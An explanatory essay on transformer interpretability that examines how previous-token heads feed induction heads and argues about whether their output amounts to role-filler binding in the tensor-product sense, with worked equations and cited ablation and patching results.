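# Previous-token information in transformers as a form of role-filler binding

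## What does a previous-token head do, and what is role-filler binding?

A previous-token head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It copies information about each word of a text into the vector that the model keeps for the next word. Role-filler binding, a term from cognitive science, means recording who or what occupies which place in a structure. For "Jerry loves Paul", it means recording that Jerry is the one who loves and Paul is the one he loves. Interpretability researchers described previous-token heads in 2021 while working out how small language models continue a repeated pattern. Arguments about role-filler binding go back to the 1980s, when critics of neural networks doubted that such networks could represent structured thoughts. A previous-token head performs a form of role-filler binding if "the word before this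 one" counts as a role and the copied word counts as its filler.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. If each word and the full stop make one token, "the cat sat on the mat . the" has eight tokens. A token's place in the text is its position. For each position the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learns in training and uses wherever that token occurs. Many models also add a vector that encodes the position. Each layer then computes something from the residual stream and adds the result to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore describes the residual stream at any depth as the embedding plus everything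 the layers have added so far.

Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, a later layer can normally still read what an early layer wrote. But Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a later component can cancel earlier information by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some components do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an account of these networks for philosophers, describes the layers as never erasing anything, which is therefore a little too strong. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues also explain that the vector has room for many components' output because it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Different components can therefore write in different subspaces (sets of directions) and hardly disturb each other.

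Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. (The other main components, multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately.) From the residual stream at every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. The dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $s$ gives a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores for $t$ into positive weights $A_{t,s}$ that sum to one, and in language models of this type only $t$ itself and earlier positions take part. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at $t$:

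$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, M x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$, and $M$ is the OV map, the product of two learned matrices. One computes the value from $x_s$, and the other maps the value back to the residual stream's size. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula separates where the head reads, which is determined by queries and keys, from what it takes from there and how it writes it, which are determined by the OV map. The weights $A_{t,s}$ vary with the text, while $M$ is fixed after training. $M$ also has low rank. Values often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so everything one head writes lies in a small subspace.

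### The induction circuit, step by step

A previous-token head at position $t$ puts nearly all its attention weight on position $t-1$. The sum is then approximately $Mx_{t-1}$, a transformed copy of the previous position's vector. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified transformer in which this head matches queries to keys through their positional vectors, so its attention doesn't depend on which words are involved. Heads in trained models attend less exclusively to the previous token. The one that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model also gave some weight to the current token and the token two back.

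Now let the text run on by one token, to "the cat sat on the mat . the cat". An ideal previous-token head would leave these records:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | the | cat |
| Record of the token before | – | the | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | the |

A head in a later layer, the induction head, makes use of them. Together the two heads form the induction circuit, which works as follows:

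1. At position 3, the first "sat", the previous-token head attends to position 2 and writes a transformed copy of "cat" into the residual stream of "sat".
2. At position 9, the second "cat", the induction head computes a query from the token there, "cat".
3. The induction head computes its keys from the directions in which the previous-token head writes. The key at position 3 therefore reflects "cat" and not "sat", and it matches the query.
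4. The induction head attends to position 3. Its own OV map picks up the token that stands there, "sat", and adds to position 9 a vector that raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

Without the first step, a search for "cat" would land on the first "cat" itself, one position before the token to repeat. The copying shifts the keys by one position, so the search lands on the right token. The circuit needs at least two layers because a head cannot read the output of another head in the same layer. Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which certain characters always had the same successor within a sequence, but a new one in the next sequence. With a fixed set of such characters, the two-layer model predicted the successors with over 99% accuracy after their first appearance, compared with about 55% for the one-layer model.

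Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They note that it holds whatever A and B are, though some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of token. Elhage and colleagues had earlier tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the induction heads still attended to the right places without any grammar or familiar phrases to guide them.

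There is also direct evidence that the second head depends on the first. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports tests in which three open language models had to continue artificial repeated sequences with eight or nine previous-token heads disabled in each model. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, while disabling a matched random set of heads did not reduce accuracy in either. The evidence from OLMoE is weaker because disabling the random set already lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, compared with 0.30% when the previous-token heads were disabled. All three models started with low accuracy, so the results support the dependence but measure it only roughly. According to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still relies on matching stored context.

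If the text stops one token earlier, at "the cat sat on the mat . the", the query is "the", and it matches two records, one at "cat" and one at "mat". An idealised circuit raises the probability of both words, and the two records contain no information for choosing between them.

### The binding problem

"Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same three items, so a list of those items doesn't show who loves whom. A network loses this distinction if it represents a sentence by activating one unit per word, or by adding up word vectors, since a sum is the same in any order. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) gives the example of two sentences, one about a smart girl who saw a gray elephant and the other about a smart elephant who saw a gray girl, which have exactly the same vector sum. The same problem occurs in vision when a network has separate features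 for colour and shape. If "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" are all active at once, they could stand for a red apple and a green pear or for a green apple and a red pear. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) discusses this ambiguity as the "superposition catastrophe".

One could give every combination of role and filler its own unit, with one for Jerry as the lover and another for Jerry as the beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected this approach in their 1988 attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023) retells their reasons. Units labelled "Mary-actor" and "Mary-patient" share "Mary" only to a person reading the labels. Inside the network they are unrelated, so whatever it learns about one does not carry over to the other. Such labels also fail to show which agent, verb and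 patient belong together when there are two facts to represent. A set that contains John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, and the verbs "loves" and "hates" fits both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary".

A *role* is a place in a structure, such as the agent of "loves", and a *filler* is the item that occupies it, here Jerry. *Binding* records which filler occupies which role, in a form that later processing can use. *Unbinding* takes the combined representation and a role and recovers the filler. *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) gives an example that combines a vector for the agent role with the vector for John, combines a vector for the role of the loved one with the vector for Mary, and adds the two results. Applying the inverse of the agent vector to the sum then recovers John exactly.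 The sum preserves who loves whom because each name is joined to its role before the addition.

Logicians use "binding" in a different sense. In the formula $\forall x\,(\mathrm{Cat}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Sleeps}(x))$, "every cat sleeps", the quantifier $\forall x$ binds both occurrences of $x$, so that they range together over all objects, but it doesn't assign $x$ a particular object. Replacing $x$ with $y$ throughout leaves the meaning unchanged, whereas exchanging the roles of agent and patient turns one fact into another. Role-filler binding is closer to assigning a value to a variable in a computer program, as in `x = 3`. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) defines variable binding in this sense, as the association of variables with values. Conventional computers do this with addressable memory, where the variable serves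 as the address of the location that holds the value.

### The proposal

For a previous-token head, the role is "the token before this one", and the filler is that token's identity. The head writes the filler into the residual stream of the current position, in a set of directions called the previous-token subspace. The filler is "cat" at the first "sat", and "the" at both "cat" and "mat". When the induction head computes its keys from this subspace, it does something like unbinding.

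A small version of the binding problem arises inside a single residual stream. Compare the texts "the cat" and "cat the" at their second position, and write $e$ for a token's embedding. If the head copied embeddings unchanged, the residual stream would contain $e(\text{cat}) + e(\text{the})$ in both cases, and later layers could not distinguish the current token from the previous one. The head's OV map $M$ marks the previous token by transforming its embedding. The first text then gives $e(\text{cat}) + M e(\text{the})$ and the second gives $e(\text{the}) + M e(\text{cat})$, which differ unless $M$ happens to leave the difference between the two embeddings unchanged. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, $M$ is a product of random matrices in a high-dimensional space, so a transformed embedding is nearly at right angles to the original and easy to distinguish from it.

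*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) discusses an earlier network with relative roles of this kind, NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. Its input was the letter to be pronounced and the three letters on either side, with a separate pool of units for each of the seven positions. Smolensky treats each pool as a variable and the activity in it as the value, so one variable was "the letter before this one". He objects that these variables are fixed regions of the network, and argues that a connectionist theory should spread roles over many units, as it does fillers. The previous-token subspace at most partly answers this objection, because its directions can run across all the dimensions of the residual stream but the subspace is still reserved for one role.

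Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compared the subspace to a variable in a classical program that holds the previous token. Even if that comparison is right, it is unclear what kind of binding this would be. The head might build a tensor product representation, which multiplies role vectors with filler vectors and adds the products. It might be more like binding by synchrony, in which the units for a role and its filler fire at the same time. Or it might only be a conjunctive code, with a separate pattern for each combination, of the sort that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. It is also unclear whether recording the previous token is enough to count as role-filler binding, because "previous token" is a single role defined by adjacency, and a theory of how anyone represents "Jerry loves Paul" needs roles that do not depend on which words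 are adjacent.

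## What exactly does the head write, and how do we know?

Write $w_t$ for the vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream at position $t$. It is the attention-weighted sum from the previous section, in which $M$ is the OV map:

$$w_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, M x_s$$

The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales each vector before the head reads it. If the head attends only to the previous position, then $A_{t,t-1}=1$, every other weight is zero, and the sum reduces to $w_t = M x_{t-1}$.

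The contents of this term depend on the layer. In the first layer of a model that adds position vectors to its embeddings, $x_{t-1}$ is the previous token's embedding plus a vector $p_{t-1}$ for its position. In "the cat sat on the mat . the", the head therefore writes $M e(\text{the}) + M p_1$ at "cat" and $M e(\text{the}) + M p_5$ at "mat". These two records of "the" differ only in the position part, so a later head can treat them alike only if it ignores that part. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in a small two-layer transformer trained to look up labels in a list of item–label pairs. The first head copied token and position together, and the second layer matched almost entirely on the token part. In later layers of a large model, $x_{t-1}$ also contains whatever earlier layers have added, so the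 record can include information about the previous token's own context.

Attention is rarely so concentrated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whose strongest previous-token head places only around 60% of its attention on the previous position. The head therefore writes about $0.6\,M x_{t-1}$ plus a mixture from other positions. Suppose that at "on" the head places 10% of its attention on "cat", two tokens back. A later search for "cat" then finds a record of strength 0.6 at "sat" and one of strength 0.1 at "on". The record at "sat" still dominates, because softmax amplifies differences between scores.

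### Finding the position before

A head has no built-in instruction to look one step back. It has to produce a high score for the pair $(t, t-1)$ whatever the two words are. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of the token at position $t$ and $W$ for the product of the head's query and key matrices. In a model with learned position vectors, the score of a first-layer head splits into four terms:

$$(e_t + p_t)^\top W (e_s + p_s) = e_t^\top W e_s + e_t^\top W p_s + p_t^\top W e_s + p_t^\top W p_s$$

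The head attends to the previous position if the last term is large for $s = t-1$ and small elsewhere, and the other three terms vary little. In the trained weights that Muşat and colleagues inspected, the last term has this pattern. A grid of its values for all pairs of positions shows a single strong line just below the diagonal.

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* separates the contributions of token embeddings and position vectors to attention in another two-layer model. With position vectors alone, the head at position 8 puts all its attention on position 7. With token embeddings alone, it attends only to the marker that opens the text. With both, it splits most of its attention between the marker and position 7, and positions 6 and 8 receive about 0.07 each. Adding token embeddings therefore makes the head attend less precisely to the previous position. Even with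 position vectors alone, the head at position 1 does not attend back to position 0, where the opening marker normally stands. When the experimenter put an ordinary token at position 0 and repeated it later, the model gave the token that had followed it a probability of about 0.000007, compared with an average of 0.055 when the pair began one position later. The post does not establish whether the failure comes from where the head attends or from what the two heads do with the first token.

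GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finds the previous position less directly. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that the model's 1,024 learned position vectors form a spiral. Neighbouring points on the spiral are close together, so a query for $p_{t-1}$ would score $t$ and $t-2$ nearly as high. Several early heads instead give higher scores to later positions within the neighbourhood. The model blocks attention to positions after $t$, so $t$ itself would score highest, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one. This leaves $t-1$ with the top score. If the same word occurs twice in a row, however, the head also lowers the score of $t-1$, the position it should attend to.

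Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting both from 0) is far more precise. On average, it attends about a hundred times as much to the previous position as to the distance with the next most attention. It doesn't rely on exact position vectors, since its attention pattern stayed nearly identical when experimenters gave groups of ten neighbouring positions the same vector. It gets its information from earlier heads. Some of them attend evenly to everything so far, so their output carries some information about how far along each position is, and the less precise previous-token heads use that information.

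The words themselves also contribute to the head's attention. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split this head's weights into small pieces that each read one direction and write another. They gave the model the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The attention from "went" back to "John" came partly from pieces active on nearly every token of the sentence, and partly from pieces for names and for words that follow a name. Deleting the name-related pieces changed this attention more than deleting the general ones did.

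Many newer models use rotary encodings instead of adding position vectors. These encodings group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating both vectors by the same amount leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between query and key (*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, 2025). A head can learn queries and keys that line up when they are one token apart. For a pair that rotates by an angle $\theta$ per token, that pair's contribution to the score at distance $d$ is then proportional to $\cos((d-1)\theta)$.

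How well a pair separates the previous token from its neighbours depends on how fast the pair turns. In the usual version the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, which gives 1 at distance one and 0.54 at distances zero and two. A pair that turns by a hundredth of a radian gives 0.99995 at both neighbours, almost the same as at distance one. But the fast pair has turned almost a full circle by distance seven, where it gives 0.96, so a head needs several fast pairs with slightly different speeds. As this arithmetic suggests, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B relies mostly on the highest frequencies.

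Several heads may share the search attributed to "the previous-token head." In a model with rotary encodings, Bushnaq and colleagues traced the search to one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. The two pieces interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones, and both extend across several heads of the same layer. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it.

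### Evidence that later heads use the record

A head's attention pattern does not establish what the head writes. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported an early check of both in a comment printed with the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues. The laboratory had trained two-layer transformers without MLPs and found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. The researchers replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the loss, the model's prediction error, with the loss when they disabled the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches of the form [A][B] … [A] recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered a further 10%.

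In Scherlis's description of the weights, the previous-token head's OV map $M$ copies the token into a new subspace, and the induction head's query–key map $B$ maps it back to the ordinary token embedding. The score between a current token $a$ and a stored token $b$ is roughly $e(a)^\top B M e(b)$. If $B$ undoes $M$, the score is high when $a$ and $b$ are the same token and low otherwise.

The 99% concerns where the head looks. It says little about the content of the record, because the researchers left the OV map alone. The experiments in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* come closer to the content. They use a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and they feed chosen connections inside it with activity from an unrelated text. When both induction heads ran entirely on the unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 on predictions where induction tends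 to help. The experimenters then asked how much of this damage disappears when only the connections named in the standard account carry the real text:

| Input to the induction heads that still carries the real text | Loss difference restored |
|---|---|
| Keys: only what the previous-token head copied from the position before | 79% |
| Queries: only the current token's embedding | 51% |
| Values: only the attended token's embedding | 90% |
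| All three restrictions at once | 35% |

The record of the previous token thus accounts for most of the keys' effect, but the simple account of the whole circuit fails badly. Much of what it misses is ordinary. Other first-layer heads attend to the current token and transform its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads match on more than one token. An account that included both effects, with keys and queries drawing on the last three tokens, restored 76%. Three of the first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Treating these heads, in the queries, as if they always attended to the current token itself raised the figure to 86%. Even setting aside the difference in models, these results don't conflict with Scherlis's 99%. A previous-token head may need to attend to almost nothing except the previous token, even though the induction head's keys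 need more than the record that head writes.

All of this evidence comes from very small models of the early 2020s. Later work has analysed the weights more fully and tested larger networks. For their two-layer transformer, Muşat and colleagues could list every subspace in use: one for the original embeddings, one for what the first head writes, one for what the second head writes, and one for what the second head copies from the first. The weights, expressed in terms of these subspaces, determine the attention scores for any possible input. In the second layer, they show a single strong diagonal, which links each current token to the same token in the first head's subspace. However, the vocabulary had only 32 tokens, so the model had little need to economise on space.

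*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports a case where separate storage matters more, because the model has to distinguish a word's left neighbour from its right. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so they can use the words on both sides of a blank. In "the ___ sat", one first-layer head writes "the" into the blank's residual stream as the token on the left, and another writes "sat" as the token on the right. Disabling either head caused the largest drops in induction and shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other neighbour supported. In a decomposition of a later induction head's scores, the largest term had the same first-layer head supplying both the query and the key, so left neighbours were matched with left neighbours and right with right. A plain sum of the two words' embeddings could not have supported this matching.

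In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues traced what one head writes to the head that reads it. At "went", head 11 of layer 4 writes two things into the residual stream: that this word follows a name, and that the name is one like "John", "James" or "Joan". Head 5 of layer 5 is an induction head, and at the second "John" it attends back to "went". In their decomposition, the pieces that contribute most to this attention are one in the query that represents names and one in the key that represents words after a name. Deleting both removed the induction pattern entirely. They found no piece in the key that meant "after John" specifically. They attribute this to the number of pieces and suggest that a finer decomposition might reveal one. Alternatively, the head may match partly by category, which works in sentences like this one, with few competing names.

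Disabling previous-token heads shows which tasks depend on them. The ablations of Pythia and OLMo in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used repeated sequences. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tests a less literal task, addition in which every answer is one too high. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the pattern calls for "3+3=7". When the researchers disabled the previous-token heads of Gemma-2 9B, the model went back almost completely to ordinary addition. They also found that each of these heads conveys distinct information, so some of them probably write more than "X came before".

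Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that different heads in one layer read from and write to, and found that the overlaps were close to what random subspaces would give. By their own account, this is weak evidence that previous-token information goes to largely different subspaces. The previous-token subspace of a real model may therefore be a collection of smaller ones. Some subspaces that matter for induction may also differ from it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) derives an "induction-critical subspace" from the weights alone, but it selects directions by how strongly they interact with position vectors relative to token embeddings. These directions presumably help heads find positions and may not hold the stored token.

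### Sixty-four dimensions for fifty thousand tokens

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and heads that can pass only 64 dimensions each. The induction circuit has to pass token information through heads of this size twice. For a sequence A B … A, the previous-token head compresses A to 64 dimensions and adds the result to the residual stream at B's position, which already holds B and much else. The induction head then compresses B to 64 dimensions to move it to the end of the text. If induction works for any A and any B, both compressions have to preserve nearly everything that distinguishes one token from another.

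A model might store both A and B in 768 dimensions in at least two ways. In the first, B takes up part of the space and a compressed A takes up the rest. The induction head then sends a rough copy of B to the last position. The model can compress A heavily because the head only has to match it, but it must keep enough detail about B to predict it.

In the second, the previous-token head writes A with its sign reversed, so that the position holds $e(B) - e(A)$. The induction head recognises A in the difference and copies the whole difference to the last position. The token there is A, so its embedding cancels the negative copy and leaves $e(B)$:

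$$\big(e(B) - e(A)\big) + e(A) = e(B)$$

This scheme would have no separate previous-token subspace. Only a minus sign would indicate which token came first, and both compressions would still have to be accurate for the cancellation to work.

An interpretability researcher tested these hypotheses against the behaviour of a two-layer attention-only model whose heads pass 32 of 256 dimensions. Each test sequence consisted of random tokens with A B somewhere inside and a second A at the end. The researcher measured induction by how much the odds of B rose compared with the same tokens in shuffled order. Across the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary, the effect was fairly strong for almost every token but varied widely between tokens. It varied about as much with the choice of A as with the choice of B, whereas separate storage predicts more variation with B. Tokens with output vectors similar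 to B's also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B itself, which suggests lossy compression. But the effect fell steeply from B to its nearest neighbour and only slightly from the nearest neighbour to the fifteenth nearest, and neither hypothesis explains the sharp initial drop.

A rough calculation shows that recognising A is less of a difficulty than it seems. Suppose that compression gives every token an independent random direction in 64 dimensions. The dot product of two such directions, each of length one, averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Treating the dot products as normally distributed, the largest of $N$ accidental overlaps is about

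$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{64}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 50{,}000}{64}} \approx 0.58$$

A true match gives 1. (The approximation is too high; the exact figure for random directions is nearer 0.5.) The induction head compares A only with the tokens stored in the current text, at most 1,024 in GPT-2, and for that number the same formula gives 0.47. Softmax then widens the gap: if the head multiplies its scores by 20 before the softmax, a true match receives about 4,400 times the weight of a token with an overlap of 0.58.

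So 64 dimensions would be enough to pick one token out of 50,000 if the directions were close to random, but embeddings of related words resemble one another, and a compressed "cat" could overlap with a compressed "cats" by far more than 0.58. The calculation also ignores noise from everything else in the same 64 dimensions at that position. The expected error is confusion between similar tokens, which is often harmless for prediction because what followed "cat" is a fair guess for what follows "cats". Carrying B to the end of the text remains the harder half of the problem, though a larger model can divide that work among many induction heads.

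### Previous-token mixing in a large model

The effects of what the head writes are visible in large models. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models long random walks on a grid of unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "milk". The models learned to name valid next steps, and their internal vectors for the words formed a map of the grid. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that a model first reorganises its representations to fit the grid and then uses them to predict. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, gives a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in a walk are neighbours on the grid, so a circuit that repeats whatever followed a word earlier will always name a valid step.

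The post repeats the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a grid of four by four words and walks of 1,400 tokens. After about a thousand tokens the model puts some 90% of its probability on valid next words. Disabling heads changes this figure as follows:

| Disabled heads | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
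| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The model still improved as the walk went on without its main induction heads, but it reached a plateau without its main previous-token heads. The difference was even greater for the map, which remained without the top 32 induction heads but broke up without the top 32 previous-token heads.

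The explanation is that a previous-token head adds information from the preceding word to each word's vector. Over a long walk, each of a word's neighbours will sometimes precede it, so the word's average vector includes the average of its neighbours. The post tests this idea by taking 16 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions and adding to each one the mean of its neighbours' vectors. A two-dimensional projection of the result shows the grid. Individual positions in Llama also fit the explanation. When "math" follows "plane", its vector tends to lie between the typical vectors for the two words.

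This is good evidence that a record of the previous token is still present in layer 26 of 32 and varies with that token, but less clear evidence that the record has a separate subspace. The toy calculation adds neighbours' vectors unchanged, which the post notes a real head cannot do because the OV map has low rank. If the record lay in entirely separate directions from the current token, averaging would draw together words that share neighbours. On a square grid, diagonal words share neighbours but adjacent words never do. The observed map places adjacent words close together, which suggests that part of the record overlaps with the directions for the current token, either from the start or because later layers merge the two. The post also does not explain why the map appears only late in the walk, although previous-token heads are active from the beginning.

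### Swapping the stored token

Disabling a head shows that the model depends on something the head writes, but not which part of it matters. Replacing the whole residual stream at a position has a similar weakness. As *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes, it locates a state that matters but doesn't identify the feature within it. A decisive test would swap the stored token and leave everything else at that position unchanged.

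In "the cat sat on the mat . the cat", the record at "sat" is "cat" and the record at the full stop is "mat". For an ideal first-layer head one could exchange them by editing two vectors:

$$x_3' = x_3 + M\big(e(\text{mat}) - e(\text{cat})\big), \qquad x_7' = x_7 + M\big(e(\text{cat}) - e(\text{mat})\big)$$

Only the induction head's keys should receive the edited vectors, so that its values still contain "sat" and the full stop. If the keys depend on the stored token, the head should now attend from the final "cat" to position 7 instead of position 3, and the prediction should change from "sat" to a full stop. Damage to the circuit would also make "sat" less likely, but it wouldn't explain why the full stop replaced it.

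*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) reports this kind of swap for a different type of information. The model had to translate symbols into colours, and a late head found the right colour by an index, the position of that colour's symbol in the question. When the researchers swapped the indices of two colours, the head's attention moved to the positions expected from the swap.

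An experiment on GPT-2 small comes close to isolating the effect of a head's previous-token record. The model had to repeat the string "ninja turtle pirate" and had got as far as "ninja". Normally it gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. The experimenter changed the attention of head 11 in layer 4 so that it wrote its record of "ninja" at "pirate" instead of "turtle", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%, so the edit redirected the prediction rather than only disrupting it. But doubling the output strengthened everything the head wrote, and without the doubling the edit made little difference, perhaps because earlier heads had also written records of "ninja" at "turtle".

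A cleaner version must change every copy of the record and nothing else. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) distinguishes whole-state patching, which replaces everything at a position, from subspace interchange, which replaces only the part of the vector that lies along chosen directions. It examines how training objectives inflate the effects of directions that researchers learn by optimisation. Researchers don't need to learn the directions for a previous-token head, because the OV map already specifies which directions the head writes along. But other components may write along the same directions, so the edit has to replace only the head's own contribution.

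## Is the write a tensor product?

The tensor product representation gives role-filler binding a precise mathematical form. A previous-token head fits that form up to a linear change of coordinates, but so does almost any scheme that adds up one contribution per role.

Smolensky starts by dividing a structure into roles and their fillers and choosing a vector for each. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, he takes their tensor product $f \otimes r$, which is the grid of all products of an entry of $f$ with an entry of $r$. He then adds up the grids for all the bindings in the structure:

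$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

If each filler has $m$ entries and each role has $n$, then $T$ has $mn$ entries and can be written as a matrix with one row per filler entry and one column per role entry.

### "The" and "cat" at position 2

At the first "cat" in "the cat sat on the mat . the", the current token is "cat" and the previous token is "the". Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the binding. Let the = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), and for the roles let current = (1, 0) and previous = (0, 1). Then

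$$T = \text{cat} \otimes \text{current} + \text{the} \otimes \text{previous} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The text "cat the" would give the identity matrix at its second position, so the representation distinguishes the two orders. Multiplying $T$ by the vector for "previous" unbinds the previous token and gives (1, 0), which is "the".

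With these role vectors, the second column of $T$ is simply a register, a fixed place for the previous token. Smolensky treats registers as a special case of his scheme. The general case allows role vectors to spread over many units and to overlap. Let previous = (0.6, 0.8), which still has length one but now shares a direction with "current". The representation becomes

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

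Multiplying by (0.6, 0.8) now gives (1, 0.6). "The" comes back at full strength, but with 0.6 of "cat" mixed in. Smolensky calls this an intrusion and proves that, for role vectors of equal length, its size equals the cosine of the angle between them.

A different vector removes the intrusion. It must have a dot product of 1 with "previous" and 0 with "current". The second requirement makes its first entry zero, and the first then makes its second entry 1/0.8, or 1.25. Multiplying $T$ by (0, 1.25) gives exactly (1, 0). Vectors of this kind, called dual vectors, exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If $u_i$ is the dual vector for role $i$, then

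$$T u_i = \sum_j f_j \,(r_j \cdot u_i) = f_i$$

because every dot product in the sum is zero except the one for role $i$, which is 1.

Exact unbinding makes the result more sensitive to noise. The dual vector has length 1.25, so it can enlarge an error in $T$ by a quarter. For two role vectors of length one at an angle $\theta$, the dual vector has length $1/\sin\theta$, which is about 7 when their cosine is 0.99.

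Linear independence also requires at least as many role dimensions as roles. With more roles than dimensions, some intrusion is unavoidable. Smolensky estimates how many bindings $T$ can hold, when the role vectors are random, before the intrusions together are as large as the correct filler. This number grows with the square root of the number of role dimensions, and his formula gives about 11 bindings for 64 dimensions. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds up the sizes of errors that would partly cancel in practice.

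### The OV map as a role map

An attention head has no vector for "previous", so it isn't obvious where a tensor product could come in. The connection appears when the role stays the same and only the filler varies. Stack the columns of the grid $f \otimes \text{previous}$ into one long vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6\,f \\ 0.8\,f \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6\,I \\ 0.8\,I \end{pmatrix} f$$

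Here $I$ is the two-by-two identity matrix. The role vector has become a four-by-two matrix that multiplies the filler. Binding to any fixed role is therefore a fixed linear map of the filler, and the OV map $M$ is also a fixed linear map. If we leave out position vectors, the residual stream at "cat" is $e(\text{cat}) + M e(\text{the})$, which has the form $\sum_i R_i f_i$, where $R_i$ is the map for role $i$. This map is the identity for "current" and $M$ for "previous".

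*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the corresponding sum after two heads have acted in succession. The sum has eight terms, four token embeddings and four position vectors. According to the paper, the OV maps of the heads that wrote each term rotate it into its own subspace. A third head could then build queries and keys from any of the terms. However, when one head copies both a token embedding and its position vector, they pass through the same OV map, so they end up in separate subspaces only if they started in separate subspaces.

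For exact unbinding, a later component needs a linear map $U$ that recovers the filler from $M f$ and gives zero for everything else in the residual stream. These are the two requirements on a dual vector again, with matrices in place of vectors. Such a $U$ exists under two conditions:

- $M$ keeps fillers distinguishable, so that no two different fillers give the same output.
- The range of $M$ is independent of what else is stored, so that no nonzero output of $M$ could equally be a combination of other contents.

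Strictly, GPT-2 small meets neither condition. Each of its heads passes only 64 dimensions, so $M$ must lose some of the differences between 768-dimensional vectors. If the 64-dimensional value counts as the filler instead, the role map is the matrix that maps this value back to the residual stream, and it need not lose anything. The filler is then the head's compressed version of "the" rather than the word's embedding.

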